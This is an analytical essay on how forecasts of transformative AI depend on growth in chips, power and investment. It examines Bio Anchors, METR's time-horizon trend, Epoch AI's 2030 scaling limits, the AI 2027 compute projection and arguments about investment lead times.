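# Hardware limits in forecasts of transformative AI

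## How forecasts of transformative AI depend on hardware

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many forecasts of when it might arrive assume, explicitly or implicitly, that the amount of computing hardware behind the leading AI systems will keep growing several-fold every year, as it has recently. That growth requires chip factories, power stations and a great deal of money. If these don't keep up, many of the forecast dates will be too early, unless something else can make up for the missing hardware.

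Forecasters rarely try to date transformative AI itself, because it would be hard to assign to a single year, as the industrial revolution is. Instead, they forecast narrower milestones. Some try to date artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people do. Others ask when AI will be able to do AI research without people, or when somebody will be able to afford to train a large enough model. These milestones require different amounts of hardware, so the choice of milestone affects the forecast.

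In this field, *compute* means computing work or the capacity to do it. The unit of work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Analysts measure capacity in FLOP per second or in numbers of chips. They often convert different chips into H100-equivalents, where one equivalent is the peak capacity of a single Nvidia H100 processor. AI companies use training compute to build the final model, experiment compute to test research ideas along the way, and inference compute to run the finished model for users.

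The capability a company gets from its chips depends on software as well as hardware. *Software efficiency* is how much capability a unit of compute yields with current algorithms and training methods, and *effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a new training method lets a company build the same model with a third of the FLOP, its effective compute triples without any new chips.

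### What the growth consists of

Physical compute grows for two reasons: companies spend more on chips, and each dollar buys more computing (the chips' *price-performance* improves). Software efficiency makes a third factor. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, put rough numbers on all three. Price-performance has improved by about 1.5x a year, investment in hardware has grown by about 2.5x a year, and software efficiency by about 3x. The factors compound:

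1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10x a year and call it conservative. The two hardware factors alone give 3.75x a year, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. Ten more years at 10x a year would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

If budgets stay flat while chips and software keep improving at the same rates, effective compute grows by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5x a year. A thousandfold gain then takes about 4.6 years, compared with 2.9 years at the full rate and 6.3 years with software improvements alone. A budget freeze would therefore slow growth considerably but come nowhere near stopping it, provided that software keeps improving at the same pace. Whether it would is disputed, because researchers use compute to find those improvements.

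The software factor is also the least certain. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of about 6x a year for recent models, twice the figure they use. At 6x, effective compute would still grow by 9x a year with flat budgets, almost their baseline rate. The uncertainty about software is therefore nearly as large as the entire contribution of rising budgets. Predicting capability from effective compute requires a further assumption. Genewein and colleagues allow that capabilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, or that each equal gain in capability might require multiplying effective compute again, and they do not choose between the two.

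### Hardware as an explicit input

The fullest treatment of hardware in a forecast is still Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020's algorithms, and then when somebody could afford that much. She based the first estimate on biology, because the human brain shows that some amount of "training" compute is enough for general intelligence. According to a guide to the model by Epoch AI, a research group that follows computing trends, she framed six hypotheses about what that amount might be. The resulting distribution puts real probability on values anywhere from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP.

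Hardware enters with the second question. Cotra multiplied three quantities together: the price of compute, the largest sum that anyone would spend on a training run, and algorithmic progress. She gave each a logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists her values:

- Compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold improvement.
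- Spending on a single run climbs from about $1 million, the cost of the most expensive published run at the time, to as much as 1% of the largest country's GDP.
- Algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a total gain of between ten and a hundred thousand times.

A millionfold improvement is twenty doublings, so in this model chips keep getting cheaper for about fifty years. The median date for an affordable transformative model was about 2052.

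Critics questioned the hardware curve early. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a forum post, pointed out that compute per dollar had doubled only every three to four years between 2008 and 2018, and gave about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. It also objected that the three inputs were single guesses, so the final distribution didn't reflect uncertainty about them. One reader replied that adding uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as late ones, and I think most forecasters would agree. Another reader noted that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes perhaps twenty-five, so at those rates factories would take up all of world output by about 2080. That is a sound reason to distrust a fifty-year exponential, but it has little bearing on the next five years.

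Six years of data have since shown that the model's main error was in software progress rather than hardware. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reviews the forecasts using a report card by John Crox. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, came fairly close on spending and the price of compute. But they expected software efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it tripled each year. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, while the observed rate was 10.7x (about 3.6x from hardware multiplied by 3.0x from software). When Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's version, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

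The error arose because Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers that measured how much less compute later models needed to match a 2012 system. Later research found that the apparent speed of software progress varies about tenfold with the task, and matching an old system is an easy task. Current forecasts, like Cotra's, use a single growth rate for "software efficiency", which obscures that variation.

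The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the whole model added little to the assumption that Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, would continue. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* answers that AGI now looks likely to arrive before Moore's law ends. If so, the limit on chip improvement no longer affects the forecast, but the limit on spending still does, because spending is growing faster than chips are improving and must eventually stop outgrowing the economy.

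### Hardware hidden inside a trend

Another popular kind of forecast does not explicitly include hardware. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a logistic curve to the chance of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours. The tasks are also self-contained and have answers that a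 program can check, so the horizon does not cover everything an employee does in two hours.

The horizons rise exponentially with release date, and forecasters extrapolate this trend. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that the doubling time had been about seven months since 2019, and possibly shorter since 2024. In January METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, on which the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. A correction in March reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, as METR (2026) reported in a check of its modelling assumptions. The doubling time commonly used now is four months, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives.

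These differences in doubling time greatly affect extrapolations of the trend. Going from a 16-hour task to one that takes a working year of 2,000 hours requires seven doublings, which would take about four years if each takes seven months, 28 months if each takes four months, and 20 months if each takes 89 days.

Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 1.1 tasks, because only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR also estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, and could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, growth is still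 exponential on some of the work that a program can check, while models remain weaker on work that needs judgement. METR's staff did not find one of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons without assuming that task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The usual assumption holds fairly well outside that range, so the finding casts more doubt on the older part of the trend than on the recent part.

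Every recent point on the time-horizon plot is a model from an industry whose compute was growing several-fold a year, so extending the line assumes that this growth, or something equally effective, will continue. Some of the recent speed may even come from a one-off shift in how companies use their chips. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the growth in horizons at about 10x a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of compute spending. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning by moving compute from other uses while that spending is small, but once it is a large part of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. The fitted line has no term for compute, so a reader who expects a chip shortage has to add a separate assumption about how horizons respond, for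 instance that they grow in proportion to compute.

Another objection to these extrapolations would hold even if chips were unlimited. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they far exceed what companies see in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast progress, but it means the agents have even odds of success only on real research tasks of a few hours at most, well short of the 16 hours at which METR's tasks stopped giving reliable measurements.

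### Hardware as a separate projection

Scenario writers often start from a projection of compute instead. AI 2027, a month-by-month story of AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, is based on their separate projection of the leading company's compute. Readers can check such a projection against the plans of chipmakers and power companies, which is hard to do with a trend line through time horizons. The next step is weaker because it relies on a judgment of how much faster research goes with given numbers of chips and AI researchers. Forecasters who agree on the compute can still disagree by years because they judge this speedup differently.

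### The argument in premises

The case that hardware will hold up the forecasts has three premises and a conclusion.

1. If software keeps improving at its present pace, reaching the forecast milestone on time takes continued fast growth in compute.
2. That growth depends on factories, power and money that may not arrive in time.
3. Software cannot speed up enough to cover the shortfall.

So the milestone comes later or takes another form, such as a very capable system that is too expensive to run in large numbers.

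The first premise is much easier to defend if the milestone is a system far beyond today's best AI than if it is making today's best AI available to everyone. Cheaper chips and better software may be enough to reach the second milestone. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even with no further growth in investment, the cost of running a fixed AI workload would fall by at least 4x a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

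Those who expect hardware to keep growing fast until about 2030 reject the second premise. They can accept the first and need no opinion on the third. They need to claim only that the growth will continue until the milestone is reached. Much of the argument with them is therefore about *lead times*, the years between deciding to build computing capacity and first using it.

Those who expect compute growth to slow before the milestone rely on all three premises. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance and treats them as independent should give the conclusion about a one in three chance. The premises are not quite independent, though. A company short of chips runs fewer experiments, so the shortage that makes the second premise true also makes the third more likely.

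The remaining camp rejects the third premise. The boldest version of this view is a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace while the hardware stays fixed. Interest in this idea rose sharply in November 2026, when METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range for this speedup as about 1.3x to 3x and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

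I would not base a forecast on that last point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most likely to show a shortage of compute. The speed-up also came while the industry's hardware was still growing fast. It is decent evidence that AI can accelerate research, but weak evidence about what happens when the supply of new chips stops.

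### Less compute, slower growth, sudden loss

"Hardware limits" can mean three different things, and people in the debate often conflate them. For example, a company might plan to multiply its compute by 3.75 every year, the hardware rate calculated above.

If an AI developer gets only half the chips it planned but keeps the same growth rate, it reaches every level of compute about six months late. This delay is modest and doesn't grow over time.

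Slower growth is much worse. Say the company keeps spending the same amount on chips each year, so that its compute grows only as fast as chips improve, at 1.5x a year. After one year it has 40% of the compute it planned, and after three years about 6%. It takes nearly ten years to reach the level it planned for year three.

The effect of a sudden loss of compute, through war, sabotage or a government order to switch machines off, depends on what is lost. A company that loses data centres still has its trained models as files, but it can run fewer copies of them and test fewer ideas. If chip factories are lost, installed chips keep working, but compute grows more slowly over the following years.

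## The view that hardware will keep growing fast until about 2030

Much of the case for continued growth comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and that figure was growing about 4x a year. Six more years at that rate would bring it to about 2 × 10^29. A model trained with that much compute would exceed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote only rudimentary text. Epoch investigated whether any physical limit would rule out such a run by 2030.

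### Four limits on a training run

Epoch estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow on its own. It split the power limit into two cases, because a company can train a model at one site or across many.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) at the site |
| Power, linked sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 to 45 GW across the US |
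| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or their equivalent) |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | a run of at most nine months |

The power estimate scales up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed per FLOP to a quarter, less precise arithmetic to halve it again, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power by a factor of 24, so the run needs about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW.

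To estimate the power supply, Epoch assumed that US data centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary data centres would use 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the company with the largest share had a third of the 30 GW and used 80% of it for one training run, the run would have about 8 GW, slightly more than it needs. The company would have to split the run across several sites, but training can be split fairly well because the sites only have to exchange updates after each batch of data. Even on an 11,000 km loop of fibre, the signal delay adds only about a tenth of a second per update.

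Chip supply is a looser constraint. The target run needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch's central projection allowed for about 100 million, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. That projection is based on chip production growing by 30% to 100% a year, in line with the plans of advanced packaging and memory suppliers at the time.

Data is the most uncertain of the four constraints. All the text on the indexed web would support a training run of only about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, so reaching the target depends on how much models can learn from images and video. Epoch left out synthetic data, which AI models generate, though it thought such data would probably help. Latency matters because a model has to finish one batch of data before it starts the next, and each batch takes a minimum time to pass through the model's layers. This limits how many batches a model can process in nine months, but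 still allows a run well above the target.

Together, the four limits allow about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is also where the trend leads. Power is the tightest limit, followed by chips. Epoch nevertheless considered power easier to expand than chips. Many firms can build power plants, the US added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, and a company can afford new plants because they cost much less than the chips they supply. The company would have to plan three to five years ahead.

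Epoch deliberately assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting. That assumption now looks too cautious. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, the world had about 30 GW of AI data centres at the start of 2026. If two-thirds of that was in the US, it already had 20 of the 30 GW that Epoch expected there in 2030.

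### Feasible and expected

Epoch concluded that a run of this size is feasible. The computers for it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch did not study whether anyone would pay for them.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion in the second *International AI Safety Report*, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They think chip production is unlikely to slow the current growth of the largest models before 2030, "if investment is sustained". They expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 GW of power, and the US to be able to support runs of around 10 GW, the middle of that range.

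Bengio and colleagues give the same estimate as Epoch for the share of the world's AI chips that one company owns (10% to 40%), so their judgement on chips probably rests on the 2024 study and should not count as independent confirmation. They say chip production could support 100,000 times GPT-4's training compute by 2030, while Epoch's central chip estimate works out at about 45,000 times. Both figures exceed the 10,000 times that the trend requires.

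The Safety Report does not predict that this growth will happen. It says future investment is unknown, and that this is a major reason AI capabilities in the coming years are uncertain. It also presents four OECD scenarios, all of which it considers plausible, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. Compute keeps growing without serious limits in the scenario where progress continues, while shortages of hardware and energy are part of the reason progress slows in the second scenario.

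Epoch AI has since gone further in *AI in 2030*, which states that exponential growth "will likely continue to 2030 across all key trends". For each trend, though, the report still argues that continued growth is feasible. Concluding that it is likely also requires assuming that investors will keep wanting to pay for it. The report lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from the trend, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which could speed growth up.

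### AI 2027's projection

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made the projection that underlies the AI 2027 scenario. He assumed that demand would be there and worked out how much compute the industry could supply. Each unit of chip area gets 1.35x faster every year, and factories turn out 1.65x as much of it, mainly because of planned growth in packaging and memory. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 2.25x a year in the world's stock of AI compute. The leading company's share of that stock also grows, by about 1.5x a year:

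2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 a year, and 3.4 × 3.4 × 3.4 ≈ 40 over three years

The leading company's fortyfold growth runs from December 2024 to December 2027. Dean's summary measures growth in the world stock from March 2025 instead, but at 3.4x a year the leading company's growth from that date would be only about 29x. The longer period fits his other figures, in which the leader goes from about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20 million at the end of 2027.

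World chip production can keep growing for longer than one company's share of it, because a company that has 20% of the chips can increase its share at most fivefold.

Training runs grow by less than the fortyfold increase in compute, because in Dean's projection the share of the leading company's compute spent on them falls from 40% in 2024 to 20% by late 2027, while the share spent on research experiments rises from 4% to 35%. Even so, he projects that a training run ending in March 2027 will use 2 × 10^28 FLOP, about ten times what Epoch's 4x trend gives for that date. AI 2027 therefore requires more from hardware in the short term than the trend would provide. Dean describes his figures for chip production and ownership as informed and fairly independent of the AI 2027 story. He is much less confident about how a company would divide up its compute, and his estimates of that depend on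 the story.

### What has happened since

The projection is hard to check against actual training runs because companies have disclosed little about them since early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the largest run of 2024. The 2030 target is 400 times larger than Grok 4's run, and growth of 4x a year would reach it in a little over four years.

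Chip sales are better documented. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. By the end of that year chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were running if chips take three months to install. Dean's projection of 18 million falls between these two figures.

The two counts use slightly different units. Dean converts chips by "total processing performance", a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* compares peak speeds in 8-bit operations. The methods agree for chips that run twice as fast when the number of bits is halved, as the H100 does between 16 and 8 bits, but they can differ for other chips, so a 10% gap between the counts means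 little. The growth rates differ by more than that. Dean expected the stock to grow by 2.1x in 2025, from 8.5 to 18 million. Epoch's tripling implies a stock of under 7 million at the start of the year, so some of the faster growth comes from a lower starting point.

| End of year | Dean's projection (H100-equivalents) | Epoch's count |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | just under 7 million (implied) |
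| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, about 16 million running |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 52 million sold, if growth is 2.6x |
| 2027 | 100 million | |

The last of Epoch's figures is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. If that rate holds for all of 2026, the stock only needs to double in 2027 to reach Dean's 100 million. The leading company is also ahead of Dean's projection. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company's compute grew about 4x in 2025, compared with Dean's 3.4x.

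Dean's projection has been least accurate on power. He expected the world's AI data centres to need about 15 GW at the end of 2025, half of what Europe 2031 reports for that date, even though his chip count was about right. Estimates of data centre power are rough, but OpenAI's figures also suggest that his was too low. OpenAI had 1.9 GW for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each, while Dean's world total implies about 0.8. If AI needs more electricity per unit of compute than Dean assumed, power will become scarce at a lower level of compute.

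Growth has slowed since 2023, though less than some headline figures suggest. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, a period that includes the rush for chips after ChatGPT. In October 2026, Epoch AI instead measured the new capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter. These additions grew about 6x in 2023 and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. When additions grow at a steady rate, total capacity eventually grows at the same rate. Total capacity tripled in 2025, so it should now be growing somewhat more slowly, as the figure of 2.6x suggests. Epoch also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

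Peak speed may also understate what the new chips can do. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year when peak computing capacity grew 2.6x. This difference matters more for forecasts of when there will be millions of AI workers than for forecasts based on the FLOP in a training run.

### Lower paths to 2030

Dean's detailed projection stops at the end of 2027, and he expects growth to slow after that. Until then, AI chips use only a modest share of the world's most advanced chip production, so chipmakers can shift capacity from other products. Once little capacity is left to shift, he expects chip output to grow about 1.25x a year instead of 1.65x.

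This would slow the growth of the stock to well below its pace between 2023 and 2026, but the stock would still nearly double every year from 2027 to 2030. If chips also keep getting 1.35x faster each year, the capacity added each year grows by about 1.7x. Dean projects that 60 million H100-equivalents will be added in 2027, so about 100, 170 and 290 million would be added in the next three years. Before subtracting worn-out chips, the stock would reach about 660 million at the end of 2030, between six and seven times the 2027 level.

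Europe 2031 projects slower growth, based partly on forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. It reports that the group earlier estimated 435 GW of AI compute by 2030, and it now expects about 370 GW by 2031. Annual growth falls from 3.4x in the past to about 2.2x today and 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns. If power capacity is growing by 1.25x a year at that point, it will reach 435 GW in late 2031 or in 2032, one to two years later than first estimated.

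These figures measure power, which grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. Going from 30 GW to 370 GW requires power to grow 1.5x to 1.65x a year. If energy efficiency also improves by about 1.26x a year, as Dean assumes, computing capacity on this lower path again roughly doubles every year.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of forecasts, expect slower growth. Their median prediction, reported by Bengio and colleagues, is that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, or an average of about 35 GW at the 2023 level of generation. If AI data centres run at 60% of capacity on average, as one Virginia utility finds for the data centres it serves, that corresponds to about 59 GW of capacity. Dean forecasts 50 GW for the US by December 2027, so the median expert expects the US to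 reach roughly the AI 2027 level about three years later than Dean does.

### The record of earlier predictions

People who expect growth to continue often point out that forecasts of a slowdown have failed before. The best-documented case is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, about half of them experts and half forecasters with strong track records, predicted the lowest price of computing and the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared the median forecasts with Epoch's estimates in 2023 and found both already inaccurate. Since the record low price could only fall further and the record high cost could only rise, forecasts that had failed a year early were presumably too cautious.

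Other cases are consistent with this one. The forum critic who thought Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic was probably wrong. The utility forecasts that Epoch used in 2024 look too low, and so does Dean's growth rate for 2025. Forecasters who extended the spending trend did better. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch's earlier projection.

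The four failed forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because they mostly failed for the same reason. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament closed, and the investment boom that followed made almost every cautious forecast wrong.

The boom also started from a small base. When AI budgets were a tiny part of the economy, companies could double them without anyone else having to give up much, but the budgets are no longer that small. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output and equivalent to 3% of US GDP. This spending already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits.

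Suppose spending is $1 trillion in 2027 and each dollar buys 30% more computing every year. For annual additions to keep growing by 2.5x, spending has to grow by about 1.9x a year, reaching $7 trillion in 2030, around 7% of today's world output. On Dean's slower path after 2027, additions grow by 1.7x a year and spending has to grow by only 1.3x, reaching $2.2 trillion. That would be an enormous sum for one industry, but it wouldn't require reorganising the rest of the economy around AI. If spending stopped growing after 2027, the stock would still grow roughly fourfold by the end of 2030, on Dean's figures.

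The record supports a forecast of fast growth through 2027 and roughly a doubling each year after that. It gives little support to growth of 2.5x a year until 2030, because AI spending has never grown that fast from a base of 1% of world output. Forecasters on the other side of the argument put the turning point at a similar date. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

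The best reply is that AI may earn enough to pay for the hardware. Epoch AI pointed out in 2024 that the world pays about $60 trillion a year for labour, so AI that could replace even a modest part of it would justify investments of trillions. Epoch also said that investors might be persuaded early on if a model such as GPT-5 brought in more than $20 billion within a year of its release. Revenue has since grown at least that fast. According to Epoch, Anthropic's annualised revenue alone rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

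This reply makes the hardware forecast for 2029 and 2030 depend on how capable AI systems are in 2027 and 2028. If those systems can do a large share of paid work, investors will have a reason to spend several trillion dollars a year. Otherwise, spending will probably level off instead of rising as the forecasts require. A forecaster who uses growing compute to predict transformative AI in 2030 should therefore not take the last two years of that growth as given, because they depend on much of the progress the forecaster is trying to predict.

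## The view that compute growth will slow before the forecast milestones

The two most detailed arguments that compute growth will slow come from Epoch AI. They are compatible with its 2024 study, which found that growth could continue until 2030 but left open whether anyone would pay for it. In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that companies increase their compute in steps, and that each step takes longer than the one before. In May 2026, their colleague Josh You pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, which they can't do for long.

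### Investing in steps

Even if more compute reliably produces better AI, investors have reason to increase their spending gradually, because they don't know what a much larger system would earn and a wrong guess would be extremely expensive. The second phase of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. In GATE, an economic model of AI automation, the optimal investment today is $25 trillion, a result that Edelman and Ho consider dubious. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

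Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to scale up about tenfold at a time and check the returns from each step before paying for the next. If a tenfold step fails, investors lose about a hundredth of what they would have lost by scaling up a thousandfold at once. Developers also have a technical reason to scale in steps, because they want to know how well an algorithm works with somewhat more compute before they use it in a much larger training run.

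The speed of growth then depends on how long each step takes. Edelman and Ho define lead time as the time from planning a new AI model to deploying it. They estimate it from what a company has to do to get more compute at each level of spending.

| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
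| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud providers will rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice. Buying tens of thousands takes longer. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips to its research cluster. Very large sites take years to build. The developer Crusoe aimed to bring its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 GW two years after construction began, while Meta's Hyperion site, at over 1.5 GW, will probably take four to five years. Edelman and Ho's estimate for such sites is near the low end of this range because companies can open them one building at a time.

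Overall, Edelman and Ho find that lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. This is roughly consistent with the table, where going from a typical chip purchase to a very large data centre multiplies the investment by about a hundred and adds two years. The estimate is loose, and in one passage they give a figure of eight months per tenfold increase and call four months plausible.

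### How the delay accumulates

Edelman and Ho put OpenAI's compute in 2025 at over $15 billion, growing 2.2x a year. They base the growth rate on OpenAI's compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times, they expect it around 2035.

Edelman and Ho explain that the delay reaches five years because delays accumulate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a factor of 67, or 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding one year per tenfold increase just once would make the cluster only about two years late. They don't spell out the calculation, but a simple rule reproduces their date. Suppose that each 2.2x step takes one year at today's scale, plus one more year for every tenfold increase above that scale. Since 2.2x is about a third of a tenfold increase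 on a logarithmic scale, each step then takes about four months longer than the one before.

| OpenAI's compute | Years the step takes |
|---|---|
| $15 billion to $33 billion | 1.0 |
| $33 billion to $73 billion | 1.3 |
| $73 billion to $160 billion | 1.7 |
| $160 billion to $350 billion | 2.0 |
| $350 billion to $770 billion | 2.4 |
| $770 billion to $1 trillion (part of a step) | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **9.3** |

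Nine years from September 2025 is about the start of 2035. Under the same rule, eight months per tenfold increase would give 2033, and four months would give 2032.

This calculation assumes that the company finishes one step before it starts the next. If it instead orders its next data centre while still building the current one, it has to plan further ahead, but data centres would arrive at almost the old pace and the trillion-dollar cluster would be about two years late. Most of the five-year delay therefore comes from investors waiting for results, and the rest from longer construction, so an objection that deals only with construction doesn't answer most of the argument.

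### Can companies shorten the wait?

xAI built the first phase of Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when one to two years would have been normal. Edelman and Ho accept that this shows how far lead times can shrink, but they doubt that companies can shorten them enough to prevent a slowdown. A company that puts up buildings quickly still has to wait for chips, and at the top of the ladder it has to wait for somebody to build a new factory to make them.

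Companies can also apply for permits before they have raised the money. This could help most with new chip factories in the US, which typically take two and a half to three years to build, plus the time for permits. Federal environmental reviews alone took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Edelman and Ho expect the current government to be more accommodating, so their estimate of four to five years already includes some of this gain.

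Government money would make a bigger difference. A state that wanted an "AI Manhattan Project" could pay for many steps at once, and it wouldn't have to wait for customers if it wanted military power more than profit. Edelman and Ho reply that there is little evidence on how much time extra money can save. A forecaster who relies on government funding also has to forecast a political decision.

Private investors might not need to wait for customers either. Edelman and Ho suggest that investors could use better benchmarks, or measured relationships between compute and economic productivity, to estimate what a larger system would earn before a company deploys it. AI and robots might also speed up construction, though Edelman and Ho call this very speculative. That speedup would also come too late to help a forecast in which building such AI requires the extra compute.

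### The lead-time argument in 2026

OpenAI expected its compute spending to grow faster in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's reported cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, a 2.4x increase. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May that the company expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year. That is about three times the 2025 figure, whereas the old trend of 2.2x a year would have given $36 billion.

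The $50 billion is a plan, but OpenAI probably didn't fall far short of it. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's spending sped up in the second half of the year and that the company expected to burn about 80% more cash than it had forecast. Actual figures are available for Anthropic, whose IPO filing shows a compute bill of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times the $2.33 billion of a year earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

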